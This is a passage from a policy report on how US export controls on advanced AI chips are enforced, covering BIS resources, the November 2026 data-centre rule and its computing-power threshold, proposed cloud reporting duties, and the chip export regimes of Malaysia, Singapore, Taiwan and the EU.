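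Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 in *Public Law 119–74* (2026). BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The other figures come from Kessler.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
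| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The Senate may give BIS most of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414 million. But as of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year budget. The House voted in September to continue federal spending at existing levels, with a few exceptions, until 11 December (Gringlas, 2026, *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms*). Agencies generally can't expand under such a stopgap, so the new investigators are still only planned.

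Congress has increased BIS's funding by some measures but not others. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that funding for the whole agency roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concluded that the inflation-adjusted budget for core export-control work had been flat since 2010. Meanwhile, the number of licences BIS handled rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023.

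In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries. Its only post in Southeast Asia was in Singapore, so officers there presumably also covered Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. BIS now has 25 people overseas, but Kessler did not say how many work in the region. Where no officer covers a country, BIS sends a pair of agents who make 25 to 30 quick checks in a week. The subcommittee learned that these visits happen every two or three years.

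In an end-use check, an officer visits a company to confirm that it exists, received the goods, and still has them or can account for them. In about a quarter of checks, the officer finds a violation or false information, or can't establish what happened. That is a high rate, although BIS presumably picks companies it already has doubts about.

Armenia's case suggests that data alone would not be enough. Four large US chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) exported nearly 12 times as much there in 2023 as in 2021, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the country a known transit route. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, BIS made five checks for diversion to Russia in Armenia and none in Georgia, another known route.

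AI servers should be easier to police than the chips that end up in Russian weapons, which are often cheap and sold in huge numbers. An officer can account for $100 million of AI servers in a single visit to a data centre. With good notifications, an officer in Singapore could rank the region's buyers by the value of the hardware they were supposed to have, and inspect the highest-ranked first.

BIS can do much less once the servers are in China. Grunewald and Fist write that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit BIS's investigations there, and that BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Outside researchers traced many US chips to Russia by examining Russian hardware that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Grunewald and Fist explain that researchers can't do the same in China because nobody there has a similar reason to help them.

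### Computer systems from 2006

The subcommittee's staff asked BIS to demonstrate its systems in August 2024. BIS had built the core of these systems in 2006 and patched them since. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and some fields needed an exact match, so a stray full stop could make a search miss a company that was in the database.

This would be a serious problem in the Merbok example. The distributor might write "Merbok Compute Sdn. Bhd." and customs might write "MERBOK COMPUTE SDN BHD", and an exact search for one would miss the other. An analyst would need software that recognises both names as the same company, or the company's registration number in every report.

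Agents also could not search the text inside documents in BIS's system for managing investigations, so they had to open each file by hand. They could not upload Excel files either, although each seller would email BIS a spreadsheet under the draft § 743.7.

BIS staff estimated in 2022 that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. If better software halved the search time, a case that now takes 100 hours would take 60, and the same staff could handle two-thirds more cases. BIS put the cost of modernisation at $100 million over four years, which is less than the increase it is seeking for its enforcement unit in a single year. In testimony, Kessler described the new positions the increase would pay for but mentioned no new computer systems.

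More reports could therefore make matters worse at first. An anonymous tip like the one in the Georgia case could be overlooked among thousands of spreadsheets about legal sales. Transaction notifications are worth collecting if software can compare them and show an officer only the contradictions. There would be fewer suspicious-order reports, but someone would have to read each one, so BIS would need more analysts.

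### Chipmakers and their distributors

Better systems can't give regulators information that sellers never collected. In an earlier report from September 2024, the subcommittee's staff examined how the same four chipmakers controlled their exports. According to Kharon's *Senate calls out semiconductor industry for weak export control compliance*, the staff wrote that some companies were "trying to wash their hands of any real responsibility" for their distributors' part in diversion to Russia. None of the four had a compliance programme that fully met BIS's recommended practices.

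Those recommendations are voluntary. BIS told the subcommittee that cooperation works better than detailed rules and lets the agency react faster. But between October 2021 and May 2024, it reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies. BIS officials also worried that the Senate's requests for company records might make the chipmakers less willing to cooperate. A regulator that relies on companies' goodwill will find it hard to demand sales data that a distributor doesn't want to share.

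Public pressure had some effect. Analog Devices told the subcommittee it would audit its distributors' export controls every year (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate panel calls for chipmakers to boost export compliance, scrutinize distributors*, 2024). Penalties also rose, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler.

The Senate's findings apply only partly to AI chips, because Nvidia was not among the four companies and its products cost thousands of times more than many of theirs. A maker can afford to track a $266,000 server sold through a distributor, though it may prefer not to know where the server ends up.

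### What BIS tells sellers

BIS publishes some of what it knows through the Entity List and the Unverified List, which names companies whose good faith it could not confirm. In June 2024 it added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, so that a new shell company at one of them would face the same restrictions as the previous one.

BIS also writes to firms privately, and in July 2024 it published guidance on how to respond. Some letters give a supplier the names of foreign companies that may be sending goods to Russia. A "red flag" letter warns that a particular customer may be diverting goods, and the supplier has to resolve that concern before selling to the customer again. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement.

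Specific requests seem to work. The subcommittee criticised the four chipmakers for doing too little on their own initiative, but found that they acted quickly when BIS asked for something specific. A letter also makes it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. If the seller ignores the letter and the goods go to China, BIS could argue that the seller's awareness of the risk amounted to knowledge, though as of 2024 it had never brought a case on that basis.

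A private letter warning one server maker does not reach the others. When a company fails an end-use check, BIS first puts it on an internal watch list for licence applications. Other sellers can't see that list, so they may keep supplying the company until BIS names it publicly.

Reports are likely to get worse if BIS never responds to them. A compliance officer who sends BIS 50 reports and hears nothing can't tell which five were useful or learn to write better ones. The safe course is to report everything, because no one gets into trouble for an unnecessary report. If reports are expensive to prepare, the officer may do the minimum and copy last quarter's wording. Either response makes the reports less useful to BIS. This is a prediction based on incentives, since server sellers have no such duty yet, but banks have long complained about the lack of feedback on the suspicious-activity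 reports they file.

BIS could reply to the officer without revealing an investigation. It could say whether it already knew of the buyer, whether to hold the shipment for a few days, and which missing detail would have helped. It could also publish examples, with the names removed, twice a year.

Warnings also carry risks. If a seller's executives are conspiring with the buyer, as prosecutors allege at Super Micro, a letter to the company may reach the smugglers. BIS could address it to a named compliance officer and forbid that person to share it with sales staff. A second risk is that BIS is wrong about the buyer. A company on the Entity List or the Unverified List can request removal, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours to prepare, but a company named only in a private letter may never learn why its suppliers stopped selling to it.

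## What would cloud providers and data-centre operators report?

Unlike firms earlier in the supply chain, a cloud provider can see which account is using a chip, but it has no general duty to tell BIS. Since 19 November 2026, data-centre operators have had to check their customers, and some need a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule that introduced these requirements does not make operators send BIS regular reports about their customers.

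### Why renting was not exporting

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to selling computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed.

A provider that sent controlled software or manuals to a customer would still be exporting them. Americans also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran, so it would rarely know if its service was helping such work.

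BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. The law firm Nixon Peabody had already pointed out in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) that BIS's earlier opinions put the burden of compliance on the user of a cloud service rather than on its provider.

After the ultimate-parent test took effect in November 2023, a Beijing company's subsidiary in Tokyo needed a licence to buy a single AI server, but it could rent a thousand of them from a nearby data centre without a licence.

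BIS first moved away from this position in May 2025, when its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that access to these chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries, and might need a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought this put cloud providers on notice, so that BIS might treat them as knowing about a violation (*Trade Compliance Flash*, 2025). But the need for a licence still depended on what a customer's model was for, which a provider usually can't see. The November 2026 rule relies instead on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer gets, which an operator has a better chance of finding out.

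### Twelve million TPP

The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. BIS also counts indirect access, so computing power that a Chinese customer gets through a Singapore reseller still counts towards the threshold.

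Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of either chip reach the threshold. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 42 |

An operator doing this sum has to use the chip's speed for dense calculations, because TPP counts only those, according to a technical note reproduced by GOMSA (2026), a Mexican customs broker. Nvidia often advertises a figure for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros and run twice as fast. An operator who used the sparse figure would think that 380 H100s were enough.

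The threshold is low for a data centre. Ninety-five H100 servers draw a little under 1 megawatt. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS advised sellers in May 2025 to look harder at data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

A Chinese AI company could do substantial training below the licensing threshold in § 744.24. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. A company renting just under 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months without anyone needing a licence. V3 was a capable model, though it is far behind the best models of late 2026.

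TPP measures speed, so the threshold by itself does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, even though it gets about 160 times as much computing as a customer that exceeds it by renting 800 for a weekend.

It is also unclear which customers' chips an operator has to add together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese customers rent 400 H100s each from the same data centre, the first wording suggests no licence is needed and the second suggests one is. Morrison Foerster lists how to add up computing power for the threshold among the issues companies should consider raising with BIS. Until BIS answers, a cautious operator will add together the chips rented by all its Chinese customers.

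BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta count as 800 if the operator runs them as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

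### Chips that change their use without moving

The rule still applies after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents half of them to a Chinese firm. The company then needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export.

BIS can do this because an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's use. This lets it control rentals without declaring that computing power is an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the old opinions considerably but does not, on its face, overturn them entirely.

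The control therefore seems not to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes it as covering overseas data centres, and an operator in Virginia that buys its servers domestically makes no export, reexport or foreign transfer. A Chinese company could presumably still rent computing capacity there, subject to the older weapons and military-intelligence rules.

BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But these systems can run on the same chips as other AI systems. A large social media company may well want both to rank videos and to train a chatbot, and an operator that doesn't read its customers' work will have to rely mainly on what the customer says it is doing.

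Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days before the deadline to fix any problems the comments reveal.

Some operators may be reluctant to apply. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so an operator could reasonably worry that applying would amount to admitting a past violation.

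### What the operator has to tell BIS

Suppose a customer asks an operator in Malaysia for 800 H100s. BIS requires the operator to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in Country Group D:5 or Macau controls the customer or owns any part of it, even through other companies. This inquiry is broader than the licence test, which depends only on the location of headquarters. The operator would have to identify a Chinese investor with a 20% stake, but that stake would not by itself make a licence necessary.

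If the customer's ultimate parent is in Beijing, the operator must apply for a licence to serve it, and BIS will decide case by case. BIS learns about the customer from the application. But if the operator turns the customer away, § 744.24 doesn't require it to file anything. An operator that has served a Chinese company for years also has nothing to file if it drops the company before 17 February. And a customer that goes from using 500 H100s to 600 and then to 740 never appears in an application.

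BIS's explanation of the rule mentions only the reports that let American-owned companies in the five countries receive chips without a licence. Those reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and they cover chip shipments rather than cloud customers.

In practice, an operator may report to its supplier. A server maker that knows its machines will serve large Chinese customers needs a licence too, so it has good reason to ask the operator who its customers are and to put the answer in the contract. BIS could then request the information from the maker's files. This arrangement is familiar in export control, and its effectiveness depends on how much the maker tries to find out.

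### The 2024 proposal to report training runs

The Commerce Department came closer to imposing a reporting duty in January 2024, when it proposed a rule called *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The proposal covered American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

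The proposal had two parts. Under the first, each provider would write a customer identification programme to determine which customers were foreign and who owned them. The provider would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from, and it would make its foreign resellers do the same. It would certify the programme to Commerce every year.

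Under the second part, a provider would have 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip used, and the steps taken to protect the model from theft.

That is far more than a licence application under § 744.24 is likely to reveal about a model, but the duty would have covered far fewer customers. The executive order behind it provisionally used 10²⁶ operations to define a large model. A cluster of 760 H100s has a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% of that speed, a respectable rate for training, it would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese customer could therefore be well over BIS's present threshold but far below the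 one in the 2024 proposal.

Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for reports on what foreign cloud customers train. He did not revoke the January 2021 order that day, which was the main legal basis for identifying those customers.

### Customer lists in the H200 rule

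BIS does ask for the names of cloud customers in one situation, when an exporter sells chips to China itself. To get case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, the exporter must supply certifications, several of which concern remote users of the chips.

The exporter must give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures. It must also list any remote customers the buyer intends to serve that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. In that case, it must also verify that the buyer will not give military users or companies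 on BIS's lists remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) says the agency will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It does not say how an officer would confirm the customer list of a data centre in Shanghai, where BIS can do very little. The exporter depends on the buyer for the list, and the buyer depends on its customers to identify themselves truthfully.

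The list also describes intentions at the time of the application. The rule doesn't say when to update it, although the general duty to correct statements to BIS should apply if the exporter learns of a material change. A cloud company gains and loses customers every week, so an exporter that took this duty seriously would have to ask for a new list fairly often.

Even so, this rule shows that BIS is willing to ask for the names of remote users. It could attach a similar condition to licences under § 744.24 and add a quarterly update. The operator would then report on its own customers, so the information would pass through one fewer party.

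### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may give BIS stronger legal authority. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of BIS's powers. The official summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction.

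The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version the month before. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the House bill was still there in August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The bill was not among the three chip bills reported to be in the December defence bill.

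The November rule has made the bill somewhat less urgent, but the bill would still change two things. BIS would no longer have to argue that a new rental contract is a "transfer" of a chip that stays in its rack, a claim an operator might challenge in court. BIS could also reach the American data centres that § 744.24 seems to leave out, because a chip in Virginia is an item under US jurisdiction.

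The bill is mainly about licensing. Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* describes new licensing and enforcement powers and criminal provisions, but no duty on providers to report. BIS could require reports as a condition of a licence or an exemption, as it has with the five countries.

### What a provider can see without reading anyone's work

Before BIS had any rule on the subject, researchers were proposing that cloud providers report on their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, suggested that the US government set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as technology changes. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at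 any time but a chip can't be taken back once it is sold.

Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already hold most of the data needed to estimate how much computing a job has used, and to tell whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), without looking at anything confidential.

The amount of computing power a customer uses is the easiest thing for a provider to report, because the provider bills each account for the chips it used and for how long. To check a customer against the 12,000,000 threshold, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their TPP.

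It is harder to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, which is called inference. Training usually keeps hundreds of chips busy for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day with its users' activity. But developers now do a lot of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of practice answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work looks like inference from outside. This difficulty does not matter for most of § 744.24, which applies whatever the chips are doing, but it would have mattered a great deal for the 2024 proposal.

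Identifying the user is even harder. The provider sees a company name, a contract, a bank account and the IP addresses people log in from. A front company can supply the first three, and a virtual private network can make a user in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. If the customer rents the capacity to someone else, the provider may see only the middleman. The provider also can't see what a model is for or who receives it after training.

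A firm that only supplies a building sees less than any of these. It knows that a tenant's hall draws 1 megawatt, and perhaps how much data goes in and out, but it may not know the names of the tenant's customers. BIS explains that the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get a licence after a change of use. The owner of the servers and the owner of the building could each take this to mean the other.

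Even an operator with good records cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators in three countries. Each operator supplies about 7.9 million TPP, too little to require a licence, but together they supply almost twice the threshold. The company would struggle to train one model across all three sites, because the connections between them are much slower than those inside a data centre. But it could run separate experiments at each, or use all three to serve a finished model.

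BIS could spot this only if the operators reported. If they had to notify BIS of any Chinese-owned customer above 3,000,000 TPP, or about 190 H100s, BIS would learn of all three contracts and could add them up by ultimate parent. This seems to me the strongest argument for routine reports from cloud providers, since a licence requirement depends on what each operator can see by itself.

### Privacy and trade secrets

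Customers have fair reasons to dislike such reports. How many chips a company rents, and when, can reveal when it is about to train a new model. The big American clouds also develop their own AI models, so their customers are often their competitors. But the provider already has this information. A reporting duty would only add a copy in a government database, which BIS would have to protect at least as well as it protects licence applications.

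Reporting would raise few personal privacy concerns as long as the threshold stays high. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 190 H100s for a year costs about $3.3 million, which rules out nearly all private individuals. A report giving the customer's name, its parent company, the number of chips and the dates would contain very little personal data. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect much more information, and to collect it on every foreign customer, however small.

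The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law from 1986, creates a further difficulty for American providers. It generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customers' records to a government agency. There are exceptions, but a provider with doubts about a customer would want legal advice before contacting BIS. Encouraging voluntary tips may therefore achieve less with cloud providers than with chip sellers, who do not have this problem, and a reporting duty written by Congress would be safer for providers than one that BIS creates alone.

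Providers can also argue that foreign customers will leave for clouds that don't report to the US government. That was a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, which covered only American providers and their foreign resellers. It is weaker against a duty tied to the chips, because § 744.24 already covers a Malaysian or Emirati operator that uses Nvidia hardware. Customers could still move to data centres that use Chinese chips, if those chips are good enough and available.

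The remaining worry is that a duty based on the chips' purpose would give providers a reason to read their customers' work. The recommender exemption would have the same effect if BIS expects operators to enforce it. Providers would have no such reason if the duty depended only on headquarters and chip counts. To avoid the problem when purpose matters, BIS could have customers sign a statement of what the chips are for, and have operators pass it on and report if the pattern of use stops matching it.

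## Can the duties reach resellers abroad, and what do other governments require?

A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that has never dealt with an American can still break US export law, because BIS's authority covers the chip itself, whoever holds it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control reexports and in-country transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". A server subject to the EAR when it leaves a factory in Taiwan remains so after three sales between Malaysian companies.

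The November 2026 rule also limits an exemption for foreign-made machines. Such a machine is normally exempt from the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, usually no more than 25%. Morrison Foerster notes that § 744.24, the new section on data centres, bars companies from relying on this exemption when there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

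The reseller may not know any of this. An exporter shipping controlled goods from the United States generally has to print a warning on the invoice that US law restricts where the goods can go, but the fourth seller in the chain may never see that invoice. A notification rule could require every seller to pass on both the warning and the duty to report.

### When a reseller ignores the duty

BIS can fine a foreign reseller, but a company with no American assets may never pay, because courts do not normally collect another country's penalties. Extradition usually requires that the conduct also be a crime where the suspect is, and failing to report to BIS probably isn't a crime in Malaysia. BIS's strongest means of enforcement is therefore to cut off the reseller's supply of chips.

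The main way to cut off that supply is the Entity List. BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that a diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

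This low standard of proof would help enforce a reporting duty. If a reseller could not account for 200 servers, BIS could list it because of the risk, without proving where the servers went.

Pressure through the chip's maker is faster, but a distributor can get around it by buying from other suppliers. A maker can withhold repairs, software support and the next generation of chips from a distributor that doesn't report its sales. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, yet Megaspeed reportedly went on importing Nvidia chips from others. Every supplier learns of a public listing at once, although the listing would not cover a new Megaspeed subsidiary while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

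In an emergency, BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from dealing in US-controlled goods for 180 days at a time. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue the order without first hearing from the company.

BIS does not always use its full authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, BIS told genuine data-centre operators in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers that they could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips they already had.

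### Pressure on governments

BIS also warned in the November rule that Commerce would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It listed possible consequences: restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips going there, a lower status in the US export-control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

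There is an older precedent for holding a company responsible for its government's behaviour. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* describes a rule that lets BIS tighten restrictions on a company when the company's government prevents an end-use check. The company may have done nothing wrong, but BIS can't confirm that without the check.

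The countries concerned have reason to take the threats seriously. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Much of that investment is worth little without advanced chips. Malaysia's trade minister said operators should follow the American rule. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to explain how the rule applies to data-centre services for third parties.

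But Malaysia has limits on what it will accept. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he would agree to US conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but not to keeping Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). So Malaysia will continue to host companies that need a US licence to buy an advanced AI chip.

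Indonesia's help has been more direct. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. American officers cannot force their way into a company during an end-use check, so BIS might not have got this evidence by itself.

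### Malaysia's 30-day notice

Malaysia has come closest to a reporting duty written for AI chips. On 14 July 2025, its trade ministry announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips required a permit, effective immediately (The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025)).

The directive behind the announcement is much narrower. It is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's control list. A company must notify the ministry at least 30 days before moving the chips if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone may use them in a restricted activity. Restricted activities are work on weapons of mass destruction and dealings with people who do that work. The ministry then decides whether to allow the shipment and require a permit.

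*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading the directive requires no notice in other cases. Suppose a reseller in Penang plans to send 200 servers to a Shenzhen company that will use them to train a shopping assistant. Sending them without a licence would break US law, but on this reading the reseller would not have to tell the Malaysian government. The firm leaves open whether the ministry will insist on a notice anyway.

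The directive is broad in other respects. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that its main chip category mirrors 3A090, and that nothing in the text limits it to American chips. An applicant for a permit must also attach a reexport licence from the country the chips came from, so in effect Malaysia won't approve the export of an American chip unless BIS already has.

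The penalties depend on what the offender knew:

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or knowing breach | Fine of up to RM10 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both | Fine of up to RM20 million |
| Breach without intent or knowledge | Fine of up to RM5 million, up to 5 years in prison, or both | Fine of up to RM10 million |

The largest fine for a company is around $5 million (at about four ringgit to the dollar), the price of 19 servers in the Georgia case. A smuggler moving hundreds of servers could treat that as a cost of business. The prison terms are a better deterrent, at least for people who live in Malaysia.

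A notice given 30 days before shipment is more useful to an investigator than one given 60 days afterwards, which draft § 743.7 would allow. But the Malaysian duty covers only chips leaving the country or passing through it. A company can import 900 servers, or sell them to another Malaysian company, without giving notice under the directive.

The ministry said the measure was meant to close gaps while it considered adding these chips to the Strategic Items List, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*. Listing them would be a much bigger change, because listed items need a permit regardless of the buyer's intended use.

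Malaysia does not seem to have learned much from the directive so far. In November 2026, 16 months after it took effect, the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether anyone had reexported chips. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the review would also check whether shipments had complied with Malaysian law. The government has also ordered the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven newly listed companies, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026). Both steps followed American action or news reports about Megaspeed, and neither seems to have begun with a notice from an exporter.

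### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore relies on permits, which its Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires for exporting goods on its control list and anything else the exporter knows or suspects is for weapons of mass destruction. The list mostly follows those of international export-control groups, but the American 3A090 controls did not come from those groups. A company could therefore send AI servers on to China in breach of US law without necessarily breaking Singapore's. That may be why prosecutors there charged the men in the Dell and Super Micro case with fraud.

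Singapore's government has tried to discourage such sales without enforcing US controls itself. In April 2025 it issued an advisory against using Singapore to evade other countries' controls on chips and AI technology, which WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) calls unprecedented. In November 2026 it repeated that it did not condone such evasion, and said it was reviewing the new American rule with US officials. These warnings may make honest distributors more careful, but they don't give the government a record of who bought which chips.

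Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act also works through permits, but one provision comes closer to tracking. Traders in "strategic high-tech commodities" must declare the end use and end user truthfully, and may not change either without approval. If Taiwan enforced this strictly, an exporter that learned of a new end user would have to seek the government's approval before redirecting the goods. The provision has much less effect on a buyer in Thailand that redirects the goods after delivery.

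In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC (China's largest chip foundry) to its own list of restricted companies. Taiwanese exporters now need a permit to supply either with strategic goods. This supports the US controls, but the listing covers companies at the end of the supply chain, and the smuggling cases mostly involved buyers that nobody had listed.

Taiwan could contribute more through its export records. Its factories build many of the world's AI servers, and when a server ships directly to Malaysia, Taiwan's customs service may be the only authority that records its export.

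### The European duty to notify

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, contains a duty that has no direct equivalent in the EAR. Exporters already need a licence for goods on the EU's control list, to which the EU added some advanced computing chips in 2025. Article 4 deals with unlisted goods that might be meant for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
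- a military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

If the national authority tells an exporter that its goods may be for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

Suppose a Dutch reseller has an order for unlisted graphics cards, and the buyer's engineer mentions that the cards will run simulations for a nuclear-capable missile. The reseller must tell the Dutch authority and let it decide, and can't rely on a reassuring letter from the buyer instead.

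An American seller has more discretion, because it can resolve a red flag through its own inquiries and go ahead without telling BIS. If it knows of a prohibited use, it needs a licence even if no official has made a decision. The American system therefore depends on the seller reaching the right conclusion. Under Article 4, an official can compare the exporter's information with intelligence the exporter has never seen.

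However, an exporter must be more certain before the European duty applies. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on surveillance technology, which cover a neighbouring article that uses the same word, interpret "aware" as positive knowledge and say a mere possibility is not enough. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. EU countries may extend the licence requirement to exporters with grounds for suspicion, but Article 4 doesn't require them to.

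Even the EU regulation's arms-embargo clause may not cover China. The regulation counts embargoes that the EU's Council imposed by a formal decision or common position, but the EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, so lawyers could argue either way.

On a plain reading, Article 4 would not have required a European supplier to report anything if it had been in the position of the server maker in the Georgia case. The server maker had doubts about the buyer but no positive knowledge of a weapons programme. It also cancelled the order, and Article 4 covers goods that an exporter "proposes to export". A sale from a Dutch distributor to a German reseller would also fall outside Article 4, because the goods stay inside the EU.

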